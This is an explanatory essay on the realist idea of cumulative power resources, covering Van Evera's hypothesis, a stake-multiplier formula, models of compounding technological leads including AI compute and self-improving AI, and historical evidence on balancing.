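# Cumulative power resources and the intensity of security competition

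## What is a cumulative resource?

A cumulative resource is one whose possession helps a state to protect or acquire other resources. A coal and steel basin is an example. An army that captures one can keep the mills running and use their steel to make guns and rails for capturing the next. By contrast, capturing a valley that grows only tobacco adds land and tobacco but doesn't strengthen the army, and may weaken it if some soldiers have to stay behind as a garrison.

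The idea belongs to realism, the school of international relations that explains what states do mainly by their pursuit of power and the distribution of power among them. In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera proposed five hypotheses about how power leads to war. The fourth is that war becomes more likely when controlling some resources lets a state protect or acquire others. He tested three of the five against historical cases but supported this one only with argument and illustration, so most of the evidence for or against it has to come from elsewhere.

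Van Evera adapted the concept from Robert Dahl, who had used it to describe power inside a society. In a farming country where a few families own the land, a landlord can threaten to evict tenants who vote against him. Land gives him political power, and he uses that power to keep or add to his land. Under a secret ballot, the same land gives him less influence over elections, because he can no longer see how his tenants vote.

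Cumulativity is the degree to which one gain makes the next gain easier or larger. For Van Evera, it depends on how useful a resource is for getting or holding other things, and on the cost of extracting it, including policing and governing the place it comes from. Germany's arms industry is far more useful in this sense than Cuba's tobacco surplus, and a conqueror could extract Kuwait's oil with fewer police than Vietnam's crops would require. Usefulness minus cost can be positive, zero or negative, and if it is negative, the owner would be stronger without the resource.

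The same factory can also be worth less to a conqueror than it was to its original owner, because workers resist, output falls, and the conqueror has to pay for policing. Van Evera calls this gap the transfer discount. In rare cases, a resource is worth more to the conqueror. He suggests, for example, that Kashmir, with its Muslim majority, would probably cost Pakistan less to administer than it costs India. Where the discount is very large, a conqueror benefits only because its enemy has lost the resource.

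These values change with technology and politics. Timber for masts and pitch for sealing hulls were cumulative in the age of sail, but steam made them unimportant and raised the value of coal and coaling stations. Uranium ore added little to any state's power before the nuclear age. In Van Evera's account, farmland became less valuable to conquerors because nationalism made a conquered countryside more expensive to police.

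A resource can also matter indirectly, through a series of steps. American planners in the Cold War worried about Soviet bases in the Caribbean mainly because the Soviet Union might have used them to stop American reinforcements on their way to Europe. That would have made it easier to take Western Europe, which would have made it easier to expand in North America. Such reasoning is easy to construct, since a planner can always add another step, but it is hard to check because every step has to hold.

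### Kinds of cumulative resource

In his MIT course notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera lists three kinds of cumulative resource: buffer territory, assets a state can convert into military power, and credibility.

Buffer territory is land that keeps an enemy at a distance from whatever a state most wants to protect. Israel valued the territories it occupied in 1967 for this reason, and Britain often fought to keep the dominant power on the European continent out of Belgium and Holland. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) observed that expansion in search of buffers tends to lead to more expansion, because the new land needs protecting too. He quoted the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every few years he found another region that Britain had to guard for the sake of India: "Those gateways are getting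 further and further away from India." An empire that grows this way can look much the same on a map as one that grows through cumulative gains, but Britain's gains led to more only because each one created a new need, whereas a cumulative gain gives its owner new means to expand.

Convertible assets include industry, raw materials, labor, money and weapons. Van Evera considers industrial capacity by far the most cumulative resource of modern times, since states make modern military power out of it. Captured weapons convert most directly. When Germany attacked France in 1940 with ten armored divisions, three of them used vehicles looted from Czechoslovakia. Germany also used more than seven million foreign workers during the war. In the eighteenth century, rulers could turn gold and silver into military power by paying mercenaries in coin.

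Credibility is other governments' belief that a state will carry out its threats and promises. It is cumulative because a rival that believes a threat concedes sooner, so the state gets what it wants without depleting its army. Van Evera doubts that states can gain much credibility by fighting. He says most of the evidence suggests that governments pay little attention to whether a state fought in the past when they judge what it will do next. If he is right, fighting a war is a poor way to build a reputation, however valuable that reputation would be.

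### Some realist terms

A neighbor's new steel mills would matter much less if some higher authority could stop the neighbor from misusing them. But no government stands above states to make and enforce law between them. Realists call this condition **anarchy**, though the word does not imply chaos. Jervis adds that even a government content with things as they are cannot bind its successors, so other states have to consider that a friendly neighbor may not stay friendly.

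Under anarchy, states look after their own safety. This produces the **security dilemma**, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, even if no state has hostile plans. Britain, for example, once needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but Jervis points out that a navy large enough to do that could also menace any country with a coast to raid or overseas trade to cut off.

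How severe it is depends partly on the **offense-defense balance**, which is how easy it is to take territory or assets compared with holding them. Jervis separates two questions: how much a defender must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces for attack, and whether it is better to attack or to wait with the forces both sides already have. When the defense has the advantage, a state can make itself much safer while making its neighbors only slightly less safe.

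**Relative power** is a state's strength compared with that of its rivals. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains that relative power mattered so much before nuclear weapons because a state's ability to resist invasion depended on the size of its forces relative to the attacker's. The size and quality of those forces ultimately depended on a large population and an advanced economy. A country could therefore lose relative power when a neighbor's economy grew, even if its own did not shrink.

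**Balancing** means arming or allying against the state that is pulling ahead. Any estimate of cumulativity should include it, because a conqueror that gains a steel-producing region but also makes two new enemies may end up worse off than before. Van Evera contrasts ancient Rome, whose victims never managed to form an effective coalition, with the modern era, in which faster communication helps an aggressor's targets coordinate. The same region could therefore be cumulative in one century and a liability in another, even if its resources stayed the same.

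### Easy conquest, first-move advantage and windows

Cumulativity is easy to confuse with three other conditions that Van Evera also links to war. The four often occur together but concern different things, so it helps to imagine each one alone.

*Easy conquest* concerns how hard it is to take something. A powerful state could seize a bare, undefended rock in the sea in an afternoon, but the rock would add nothing to the state's strength. The few people living there have no forces to strike first with, and the rock would be just as easy to seize next year.

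A *first-move advantage* is the benefit a state gets from striking first. Two equal states might keep their bombers parked in the open, on either side of a mountain range that no army can cross. Whichever attacks first would destroy the other's bombers on the ground. It still could not take any land or factories, and neither state expects to be stronger or weaker next year, but both have a reason to attack first. The advantage can be large in practice. On the first day of the 1967 war, Israel destroyed 254 of Egypt's 385 combat aircraft and lost 19 of its own 197.

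A *window* is a period in which a state is stronger or weaker than it expects to be later. Suppose that one state has just re-equipped its army and that its neighbor will finish doing the same in three years. Strong forts on the border make conquest hard, their constantly alert garrisons make surprise useless, and the disputed district is too poor to help whoever holds it conquer more. If the first state expects war anyway, it would still rather fight this year. Many in Germany thought Russia's planned military buildup of 1914–17 would close such a window. Van Evera notes that a window gives only the declining state a reason to fight early, since the rising state wants to delay, whereas a first-move advantage gives both sides a reason to strike first.

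If the coal and steel basin were behind those forts, between two states with steady strength and alert sentries, taking it would be slow and expensive. Neither state would gain anything from surprise or have any reason to hurry. The basin would still be cumulative, provided that its owner could use the steel to take or protect something else.

That proviso connects cumulativity to the ease of conquest. If conquest is difficult everywhere, extra steel won't help a state take much territory or prevent losses that were already unlikely. Van Evera therefore holds that a strong defense makes resources in general less cumulative. The basin in the example is hard to take, but it keeps its value because territory beyond it is easier to take or lose.

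### Technology and the AI terms

The definition allows for resources other than land, and for resources gained without conquest. A technological lead is cumulative if it helps its holder produce the next advance. A country with the best machine tools, for example, can use them to build better ones. A lead can also compound indirectly, if it makes its holder richer or better armed and the holder spends the proceeds on further research.

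A state that builds a technological lead itself, unlike one that captures a basin, has no hostile population to police and no transfer discount to absorb. Van Evera thought that the move from heavy industry to knowledge-based production had made industrial economies less cumulative, because the controls that a conqueror needs to keep workers obedient would also ruin their productivity. His argument applies to laboratories seized from another country, not to a country's own. But rivals can copy a technique, unlike a coal seam, so whether a technological lead grows or shrinks depends on how much it helps the state make further advances compared with how quickly rivals catch up.

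A **frontier model** is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, so a model can lose the label without getting any worse. **Compute** is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. It consists of physical things such as chips and data centers, and it is the part of AI that most resembles a steel basin because it is expensive, has a fixed location, and can be plentiful in one state and scarce in another. An **open-weight model** is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, anyone can download and run. A developer that releases an open-weight model gives its rivals the model but not the compute used to train it.

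**AGI**, short for artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work, and **superintelligence** means AI that far exceeds them, though usage varies. Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues chose their own definitions of AGI, and the editors found that most had in mind a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level with some autonomy. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reserves the term superintelligence for AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. He calls the usual wording "more of a placeholder than a definition" and thinks it more productive to ask what such a system could not do. Researchers can check claims about a current lead by testing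 today's frontier models, but a lead in superintelligence is still a forecast.

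## Why would compounding gains make states compete harder?

A state that wins a cumulative resource enters its next contest stronger, and the loser enters weaker. Van Evera argues that states therefore fight harder over each resource. If resources weren't cumulative, losing one dispute wouldn't hurt a state's chances in the next, so it could safely concede more often.

### How compounding leads to conflict

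States gain more from expansion when resources are cumulative. A state that captures a coal and steel basin also improves its chances of taking the territory beyond it. It may therefore accept a war even if the basin's output alone would never make up for the losses.

Losses also become more dangerous, because the basin's former owner no longer has the steel it needs to defend the rest of its territory. Jervis thinks the security dilemma is driven most strongly by the fear of being exploited, which happens when a state holds back and its rival does not. States that could survive being exploited can wait and see what a rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore minor changes on the European continent because the sea protected it, but Austria could not because it had strong powers on its borders.

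American officials had a similar disagreement about the hydrogen bomb, which they called "the super". Those who opposed a crash program thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Jervis quotes the supporters' reply: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

A state that fears such losses resists its rivals' gains more fiercely and may destroy resources it cannot hold. Van Evera's examples are the Allied bombing of German and Japanese industry and the scorched-earth policies of retreating armies.

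When gains are cumulative, even a small concession can lead to a large loss. This makes it riskier for wary states to cooperate by breaking a large bargain into small ones, which often works because neither loses much if the other cheats once. Jervis thinks wars between satisfied states would be much more common if international politics were not usually a series of small transactions. In 1950, the American planning document NSC 68 warned that "any substantial further extension" of the area under Soviet control might make it impossible to assemble a strong enough coalition against it. Van Evera points out that "any" implies that every region is essential to the defense of every other. In his MIT course notes, he adds that states that fear such snowballing join even the wars their allies start, because they expect to be next if an ally falls.

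States may also fight over minor assets because of what those assets lead to. In 1903, a British army memorandum on the defense of India considered a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line there, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain a considerable offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum concluded in favor of building and, Jervis notes, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

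Van Evera thinks peace is most fragile when many cumulative resources lie exposed near borders, where a small advance can capture enough of them to support a larger one. He thinks peace is safest when these resources are entirely out of an attacker's reach, as American missile submarines were during the Cold War.

Finally, spending now increases a state's future capacity. Suppose two states invest the same amount in a resource that grows by 10 percent a year, but one starts three years later. The late starter will always have about a quarter less unless it invests a third more. Each state therefore has a reason to spend early, even if both would rather spend the money on something else.

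The same reasoning can make a state wary of a profitable trade deal. If a deal brings it 5 units and its rival 7, both are richer, but the rival might use the extra 2 to gain an advantage elsewhere. Van Evera observes that scholars who expect governments to worry about such relative gains assume that gains are cumulative. If they were not, the state could take its 5 units and ignore the rival's 7.

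### The stake multiplier

Van Evera puts his hypothesis in words, but a simple formula shows how fast the stakes can rise. Let *k* be the number of further units that each unit gained brings in the next round. A gain of 10 units brings another 10*k*, which brings another 10*k*², and so on. If *k* is at least 0 but less than 1, the total is:

10 + 10*k* + 10*k*² + 10*k*³ + … = 10/(1 − *k*)

At *k* = 0, the gain is worth 10. At *k* = 0.5, it brings 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. At *k* = 0.9, the total is 100. At *k* = 1, every round adds another 10, so the total has no limit, and above 1 each round adds more than the last. In practice, growth would stop when rivals blocked it or there was nothing left to take.

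Now suppose that a state would lose 30 units in a war to win the 10 units. If it compared only these numbers, it would fight at *k* = 0.9 but not at *k* = 0.5, and it would be indifferent at *k* = 2/3. The prize and the war losses are the same in all three cases, and only the later gains that the state expects from the prize differ.

When *k* is high, most of the stake lies far in the future. At *k* = 0.5, the first two rounds bring 15 of the eventual 20 units. At *k* = 0.9, it takes seven rounds to bring half of the eventual 100, and the state could lose any of the contests along the way. A high *k* also makes small errors in estimating it matter more, so officials who overestimate it slightly can greatly overestimate what they stand to lose. Raising the estimate from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the stake from about 17 to 20, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the stake from 50 to 100.

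The formula keeps *k* constant, although a conqueror may take the easiest targets first and find the later ones harder to govern. It also does not show that a higher stake must lead to war, since two states that agree on what a prize is worth could divide it if each could trust the other to keep the bargain.

### Where realists put the variable

Cumulativity fits easily into Jervis's account of incentives, although his two main variables are whether the defense has the advantage and whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones. He argues that states are more likely to cooperate when they would gain little by exploiting each other and lose little by being exploited. Cumulativity raises both the possible gain and the possible loss. He also notes that a state might not want its neighbor's land because the land lacks raw materials, is expensive to garrison, or has a population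 that would be hard to absorb. Van Evera would count most of these as reasons for low cumulativity.

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann define the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They include cumulativity among the factors that determine this ratio, along with technology, geography, the size of forces, and nationalism. In a long campaign, an attacker that can use captured factories to supply its next advance needs to bring fewer forces of its own, so the ratio falls and the offense has more of an advantage.

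If cumulativity is part of the balance, a researcher cannot compare its effect with that of easy conquest, because a change in one is by definition a change in the other. The ratio also suits gains that arrive during the war better than gains that arrive later. A captured basin that takes ten years to rebuild does not help the present campaign, but it may decide the next war. A state can also build a cumulative technological lead at home, without any attack whose cost could go into the ratio.

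Glaser's later book, *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), explains a state's choice between competing and cooperating by its motives, its power, the offense-defense balance, and what it knows about its rival's motives. Cumulativity is not a separate main variable, but it can still affect that choice through the offense-defense balance. However, a state that wants only security will respond to cumulativity differently from one that wants to expand for its own sake.

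John Mearsheimer's offensive realism comes closer to assuming that power resources are always cumulative. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argues that great powers try to gain as much power as they can, because none can be sure of the others' intentions and the strongest state is the safest. He emphasizes wealth and population because states build armies from them. In his theory, a state therefore has a reason to want almost any large gain in resources.

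Van Evera disagrees with realists who think the international system rewards aggression. He says they usually compare states' total power, when they should ask what kind of power each state has, including whether it can use one gain to make another. He groups Mearsheimer with the realists who look mainly at totals. He thinks the power to turn gains into further gains varies greatly, and that aggressors usually end up contained or destroyed. If he is right, two states with the same total power could face very different incentives to expand.

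### Cumulativity and the ease of conquest

The two conditions can occur separately, though Van Evera expects them to reinforce each other. The table gives a case for each combination, based on the territory's actual value rather than what governments believed at the time.

| | Conquest was easy | Conquest was hard |
|---|---|---|
| **High cumulativity** | Western Europe, 1940: Germany quickly took industrial countries and put their factories to work for its war effort. | The Western Front, 1914–18: coal and steel regions were valuable to both sides, but armies fought for years over small advances. |
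| **Low cumulativity** | The partition of Africa, 1880s and 1890s: European states took large territories with small forces, and most added little to their strength in Europe. | Vietnam, 1965–73: the United States fought a long war over a country whose resources mattered little to American power. |

The two cases in the top row involved some of the same land. Germany won quickly in 1940 and could use its gains in further campaigns. In the First World War, industrial regions were valuable mainly because each side needed shells and guns to outlast the other. High cumulativity can therefore make a war longer and more destructive even if it doesn't allow anyone to expand quickly.

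European states conquered a great deal of land in Africa but settled most of their rival claims by negotiation, a pattern that a theory of easy conquest alone would probably not explain. Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, a small outpost on the upper Nile. British leaders cared about it mainly because they thought control of the Nile affected Egypt, and Egypt affected the route to India.

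Vietnam is the hardest case for the hypothesis if it depends on actual rather than perceived cumulativity. Conquest was difficult and would yield little, so the United States should have had little reason to fight. But many American officials believed in the domino theory, that the fall of one state would make the next easier to capture. President Eisenhower had also called Indochina a crucial prize because of its tin and tungsten. The decision to fight makes more sense if officials' beliefs about cumulativity drove it.

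These four cases illustrate the argument but cannot test it, because a different choice of cases might give a different picture.

### Balancing, ease of conquest and motives

Balancing by other states may offset much of what a state gains. Jervis notes that after 1871 Bismarck had trouble getting other powers to help him preserve the status quo because his earlier aggressions had made them mistrust him. If balancing lowers *k* from 0.9 to 0.5, the 10-unit prize is worth 20 units instead of 100. Strong enough balancing could make *k* negative.

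The prospect of balancing is a serious objection for a state deciding whether to expand, and how often balancing works is a historical question. But it is a weaker objection to the claim that cumulativity makes states compete harder. States that arm and form alliances to stop a rival from accumulating power are already competing harder, even if the rival gains nothing. An expansionist state may also hope to finish its conquests before its opponents can organize. Balancing would reduce competition only if every would-be conqueror expected it and chose not to expand.

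Another objection is that cumulativity may just be offense dominance under a different name. Van Evera gives this some support by arguing that easy conquest makes states both expand in self-defense and resist others' expansion because it makes resources more cumulative. To separate the two, a researcher would have to compare targets that were equally easy to take but differed in how much they helped with the next conquest. If states competed no harder for steel than for tobacco, cumulativity would add nothing to the explanation.

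Even a good measure of offense dominance might not show how much states suffer from competition. The formal model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* has two states that choose how much to arm and then decide whether to attack. They do best when the defense has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to deter an attack. As the offense gains the advantage, their welfare first falls and then partly recovers. The model concerns offensive advantage, not cumulativity, but it is a reason to doubt that every increase in a dangerous condition leaves states worse off.

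Motives may matter more than either condition. Britain and France each welcomed the other's rearmament after Hitler came to power, because each expected the other to use its forces against Germany. They would have been alarmed if Germany had owned the same factories. Cumulativity therefore seems to magnify a rivalry more than it creates one. A state can tolerate a large cumulative gain by a neighbor it trusts. If a state wants to conquer for ideological reasons, it may attack even when the gain is small. But a gain that compounds for twenty years could outlast the friendly government that made it.

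### Rare in fact, common in belief

Van Evera thinks high cumulativity is rare, especially in the modern world, and that governments often see it where it doesn't exist. He finds this mistake among hawks in both aggressor and status quo states. In the early Cold War, American hard-liners thought Eurasia's resources were highly cumulative and argued for rolling back Soviet power. George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, favored more restraint, partly because he thought an empire would struggle to keep control of distant provinces.

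Van Evera accepts that industry was highly cumulative in the mid-twentieth century, and that Germany gained a great deal of power from the countries it occupied. But he thinks several changes have since reduced what conquerors can gain. Modern governments can redirect their economies when an enemy cuts off supplies, so they need less territory to be secure. Cheap small arms and land mines have made occupation harder. Other changes, such as urbanization, have helped conquerors, because cities are easier to police than countryside. He concludes that governments have overstated cumulativity more often than they have understated it.

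His evidence for this is thinner than for some of his other claims. He cites several studies, one of them his own, to show that Americans exaggerated the value of the Third World during the Cold War. But he says that scholars had paid the question little attention, because hawks and doves rarely stated their assumptions about cumulativity. He dates the first study of cumulativity in industrial regions to 1996, three years before his book.

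The hypothesis also lacks the case studies that Van Evera gave three of the others. He links about seven major wars since 1740 to first-move advantages and nine since 1756 to windows, but gives no such count for cumulativity. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) tested the effects of easy conquest on Europe and the United States since 1789 and on ancient China. In a review of Van Evera's book, the political scientist Allan Stam judged that Van Evera had succeeded in setting out his hypotheses but was less successful in testing those on first-move advantages, windows and easy conquest.

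Basing the hypothesis on whether leaders believe gains compound, rather than on whether they actually do, makes it apply to more wars but also makes it easier to misuse. After any war of expansion, a historian could claim that the attacker must have expected its gains to compound. Leaders who want a war for other reasons can also cite cumulativity to justify it. Better evidence would be private records from before the decision in which officials explain what they expect to take next and how the first gain would help, along with signs that they became less willing to fight when that expectation weakened.

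## When does a lead grow by itself, and when does it shrink?

A steel basin may double its owner's output in ten years, but a rival with its own basin also grows in that time. Compounding alone therefore doesn't make a lead last. The leading state also has to grow faster than its rival, even though the rival can copy the leader's methods and look for allies.

### Two states and one growth law

The following model is an illustration, not an estimate for any real state. Let *A* be a state's capability, in some unit such as industrial output, and let it grow at the rate

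d*A*/d*t* = *k*·*A*^β

Here *k* (not the *k* of the stake multiplier) is how productively the state turns what it has into growth. The exponent β (beta) is how strongly growth depends on what the state already has. At β = 1, a state with twice the capability adds twice as much in the same time. It adds less than twice as much when β is below 1, perhaps because the easiest improvements come first, and more than twice as much when β is above 1. The philosopher Toby Ord starts from the same equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where he models AI that helps to build better AI. Economists also use it widely in theories of growth.

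Suppose the leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1, and each grows for one period at its initial rate.

| | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| β = 0.5, *k* = 0.5 | 2.71 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.21 |
| β = 1, *k* = 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| β = 2, *k* = 0.25 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.4 | 1.75 |

The gap widens in all three cases, but the ratio of leader to follower depends on which grows by the larger percentage. At β = 0.5, the ratio falls because the leader grows by 35 percent and the follower by 50 percent. At β = 1, it stays the same because both grow by 50 percent. At β = 2, it rises because the leader grows by 50 percent and the follower by only 25 percent.

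The figure of 2.4 also depends on how often gains compound. If they compounded continuously, the ratio at β = 2 would reach 3 after one period, because the leader would reinvest its gains at once. Ord points out that real feedback comes in rounds, since developers have to finish a new AI system before they can use it to build the next one. The shorter the rounds, the more a lead of this kind grows in a year.

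So far both states have had the same *k*. Biologists apply the same equation to molecules that copy themselves, and they have slogans for what happens when some competitors are more productive than others. Karev and Koonin (2013) report in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* that an exponent below 1 means "survival of everybody", one equal to 1 means "survival of the fittest", and one above 1 means "survival of the common".

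The same holds for the two states. At β = 0.5, the follower could hold the ratio at 2 with a *k* of only about 0.35 against the leader's 0.5. At β = 1, it would have to match the leader's 0.5, and any higher *k* would let it eventually overtake the leader. At β = 2, it would need a *k* of 0.5 against the leader's 0.25 to avoid falling further behind, so a state with a large enough head start can stay ahead of a much better-run rival.

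Modern economies have looked more like β = 1. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* reports that income per person in the most advanced countries has grown about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration. Over the past 10,000 years, however, growth rates rose greatly, which looks more like β above 1. Neither pattern shows the effect of β alone, because countries were also trading with and copying one another.

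### Imitation, balancing and interference

If the follower in the β = 1 case also closes 30 percent of the initial gap by copying the leader, it reaches 1.8 instead of 1.5, and the ratio of leader to follower falls from 2 to about 1.67. The leader grows as fast as before, and the gap still widens, from 1 to 1.2.

At β = 1, any imitation shrinks the ratio, but at β = 2 the ratio can hold or rise despite some imitation. In the example, it stays at 2 if the follower copies a quarter of the gap and rises if the follower copies less.

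In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the research group Forethought asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. The objection it takes most seriously is that other countries could imitate the leader. It notes that Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century by adopting technologies that others had already developed. A follower avoids many of the failures involved in discovering a technique because it already knows that the technique works.

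Balancing can also reverse the result. Suppose that β = 2 and the leader, at 2, faces three followers at 1 each. If the followers grow separately, each falls further behind. If they pool their research and markets so that they grow as a single unit of 3, they reach 5.25 in one period while the leader reaches 3, because the strong feedback now favors the coalition.

Forethought argues that because the United States produces about a quarter of world output, a trading bloc of all the other countries would outgrow it if growth accelerated everywhere at once. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output. This assumes that the partners combine perfectly, but real allies duplicate work and keep secrets from each other.

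A leader can also slow the follower through denial, which means keeping technology or supplies from it, for example through export controls. If denial halved the follower's own growth in the β = 1 case, the ratio would rise to 2.4, the same as at β = 2 without denial. Someone who saw only the ratio could not tell whether the lead was compounding or the leader was holding its rival back. If the follower still copied 30 percent of the gap, the ratio would be about 1.94, so even this much denial would not quite offset the copying.

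Denial also costs the leader money, because its companies lose sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

Seizing resources from the follower raises the ratio by both adding to the leader's total and reducing the follower's. If the leader took 0.2 units from the follower at the end of the β = 1 period and could use all of them, the ratio would jump from 2 to about 2.5. The transfer discount would make that increase smaller. Taking unclaimed resources doesn't reduce anyone else's total. Forethought's example is solar energy in space, where a country would raise its share of the total only if it could grab more than in proportion to its size.

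Repeated fighting can have its own exponent. Suppose two states divide a prize in proportion to their forces raised to the power *m*. With forces of 2 to 1, they split it 1.4 to 1 if *m* is 0.5, 2 to 1 if *m* is 1, and 4 to 1 if *m* is 2. If each state spends its share on forces for the next round, a lead shrinks when *m* is below 1, holds when *m* is 1, and grows when *m* is above 1, much as it does with β.

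Economists have disagreed about how much such an exponent determines the outcome. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, found that anarchy can last only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone earns enough to survive. But Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, modeled each side as a group whose members may leave the fighting to one another, and found that the balance between fighting and production stays stable even when fighting is very decisive. A state's ability to mobilize its own people may therefore matter as much as the exponent.

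### Gap, ratio and lag

A follower's lag is the number of months it takes to reach the level the leader has now. Suppose the follower moves along the same path as the leader, four months behind. Its lag stays at four months whatever β is, because when the leader speeds up, the follower speeds up by the same amount four months later.

How much those four months matter depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every seven months, a leader four months ahead is about 1.5 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every four months, the ratio is 2, and if it doubles every month, the ratio is 16. In general, the ratio is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. This is why Ord expects self-improving AI to widen the difference between a leading system and a rival "a few months behind", even if the lag in months never grows.

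A lead measured in months can also grow while the leader's relative strength stays the same. If progress slows so that capability doubles every eight months instead of every four, a leader that stays twice as capable as its rival will see its lead lengthen from four months to eight, because the rival will need longer to double its capability.

| Outcome | Meaning | Does it count as strong cumulativity? |
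|---|---|---|
| Growing absolute gap | The leader's capability minus the follower's rises. | No. The gap can widen while the follower is catching up in relative terms. |
| Growing ratio | The leader's capability divided by the follower's rises. | Yes, if it still rises after imitation and balancing, and without the leader holding the follower back. |
| Lengthening lag | The follower needs more months to reach the leader's earlier level. | Only if the ratio is rising for the same reasons. |

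A resource is therefore strongly cumulative if and only if the ratio would keep rising, after imitation and balancing, even if the leader did nothing to hamper its rival. A ratio that rises only because of export controls does not meet this condition, since the lead would stop growing if the controls ended. The resource may still be cumulative in the ordinary sense if owning it gave the leader something to withhold. A lengthening lag is good evidence of a rising ratio as long as progress in general is not slowing down.

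The test requires a sensible unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which researchers usually compare by Elo rating. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength based on the odds of winning, so the same improvement can look linear on one scale and exponential on the other. If one program always has twice the strength of another while both improve, the ratio of their strengths stays at 2, but the ratio of their Elo ratings drifts toward 1. A ratio is therefore most informative about power when it compares things a state can use, such as steel output or research completed per month. Measuring the lead as a time lag avoids the problem, because the follower reaches the leader's old level on the same date whatever the scale.

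### Increasing returns and thresholds

With **increasing returns**, each gain makes the next one more rewarding. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) studies how this affects technologies that compete for users. He imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they choose more or less at random. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else chooses it too, and nobody could have predicted which side it would be. This is an example of **path dependence**, in which the outcome depends on the order of past events and not only on present conditions.

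In Arthur's model, half of the users prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they choose one after another in random order. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical version in which users initially get 2 points more from their favorite, and every ten earlier adoptions of a technology make it worth 1 point more. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even the users who prefer B do better by choosing A, so the lead is permanent. A lead of less than 20 can still disappear by chance. With diminishing returns, a large enough lead instead makes users switch to the technology that is behind, and each technology ends up with about half the market.

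Below such a threshold, luck matters a great deal. Mathematicians have studied its role with a model in which balls are thrown into bins one at a time, and a bin's chance of getting the next ball is proportional to *n* raised to a power *p*, where *n* is the number of balls it already holds. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* (Oliveira 2018) summarizes the results. If *p* is above 1, one bin eventually gets every new ball. If *p* is exactly 1, the shares settle at values that depend on chance. If *p* is below 1, the shares even out, but one bin still ends up ahead for good if *p* is above one half. A leader can therefore stay ahead permanently while the ratio of its size to its rival's shrinks toward 1.

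Arthur also argues that a small subsidy to a technology that has been shut out achieves nothing, while a large one may drive out the dominant technology. If national leads worked the same way, modest catch-up programs would fail, and a lagging state would have to either give up or make a very large effort.

But states differ from the users in Arthur's model, which assumes that both technologies are open to everyone and that nobody manipulates the contest. Puffert describes how the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis criticized the theory on these grounds, arguing that people who can foresee a bad outcome and coordinate have every reason to prevent it. Puffert replies that foresight is often poor when a technology is new. Governments watch their rivals closely, so they are more likely than typewriter buyers to act before a threshold. But this would make them compete earlier and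 harder, since help that comes after the threshold may be too late.

A capability threshold may matter more than the growth rate. When β = 0.5, the leader's ratio shrinks. But if a capability of 2.5 is enough to disable the rival's defenses, the leader reaches it after one period and the follower after three. The follower is vulnerable for the two periods in between, even though it is catching up. A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, is such a threshold.

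A lead can also shrink at first and then grow, as feedback overtakes imitation. At β = 2, if the follower copies 30 percent of the remaining gap in every period, the ratio goes from 2 to 1.94, then to 2.03, and then to 2.4. The follower keeps copying the same share, but the feedback gets stronger as both states grow. Someone who measured only the first period would conclude that the lead was fading. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects imitation to collapse past a certain point because AI systems would replace the human researchers who leak secrets or spy, but nobody has yet been able to test this.

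Growth may also reach a limit. Ord thinks accelerating AI progress would probably give way to fast but steady exponential growth once the time needed for each round of improvement stops falling, and then level off as the systems approach some limit. A follower four months behind a leader that doubles monthly is at one-sixteenth of the leader's level. If the leader then stops at the limit and the follower continues on the same path, the follower catches up four months later. The leader would keep an advantage only if it had used those months to take something the follower could not copy, such as territory or scarce raw materials.

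## Has conquest usually paid for further conquest?

Several older systems of states ended with one state ruling all the others, but coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler from dominating Europe. Many realists concluded from the European cases that balancing will normally stop a conqueror before its gains can add up.

Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007) collects studies of such systems, including ancient Greece, Rome, India and China. A companion article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* by Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), covers eight cases spanning more than 2,000 years and finds no general tendency toward balance. Threatened states often left the fighting to others or disagreed about which rival was most dangerous. Whether the leading state took over the whole system depended largely on how well it could administer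 its conquests and whether new states kept joining from outside.

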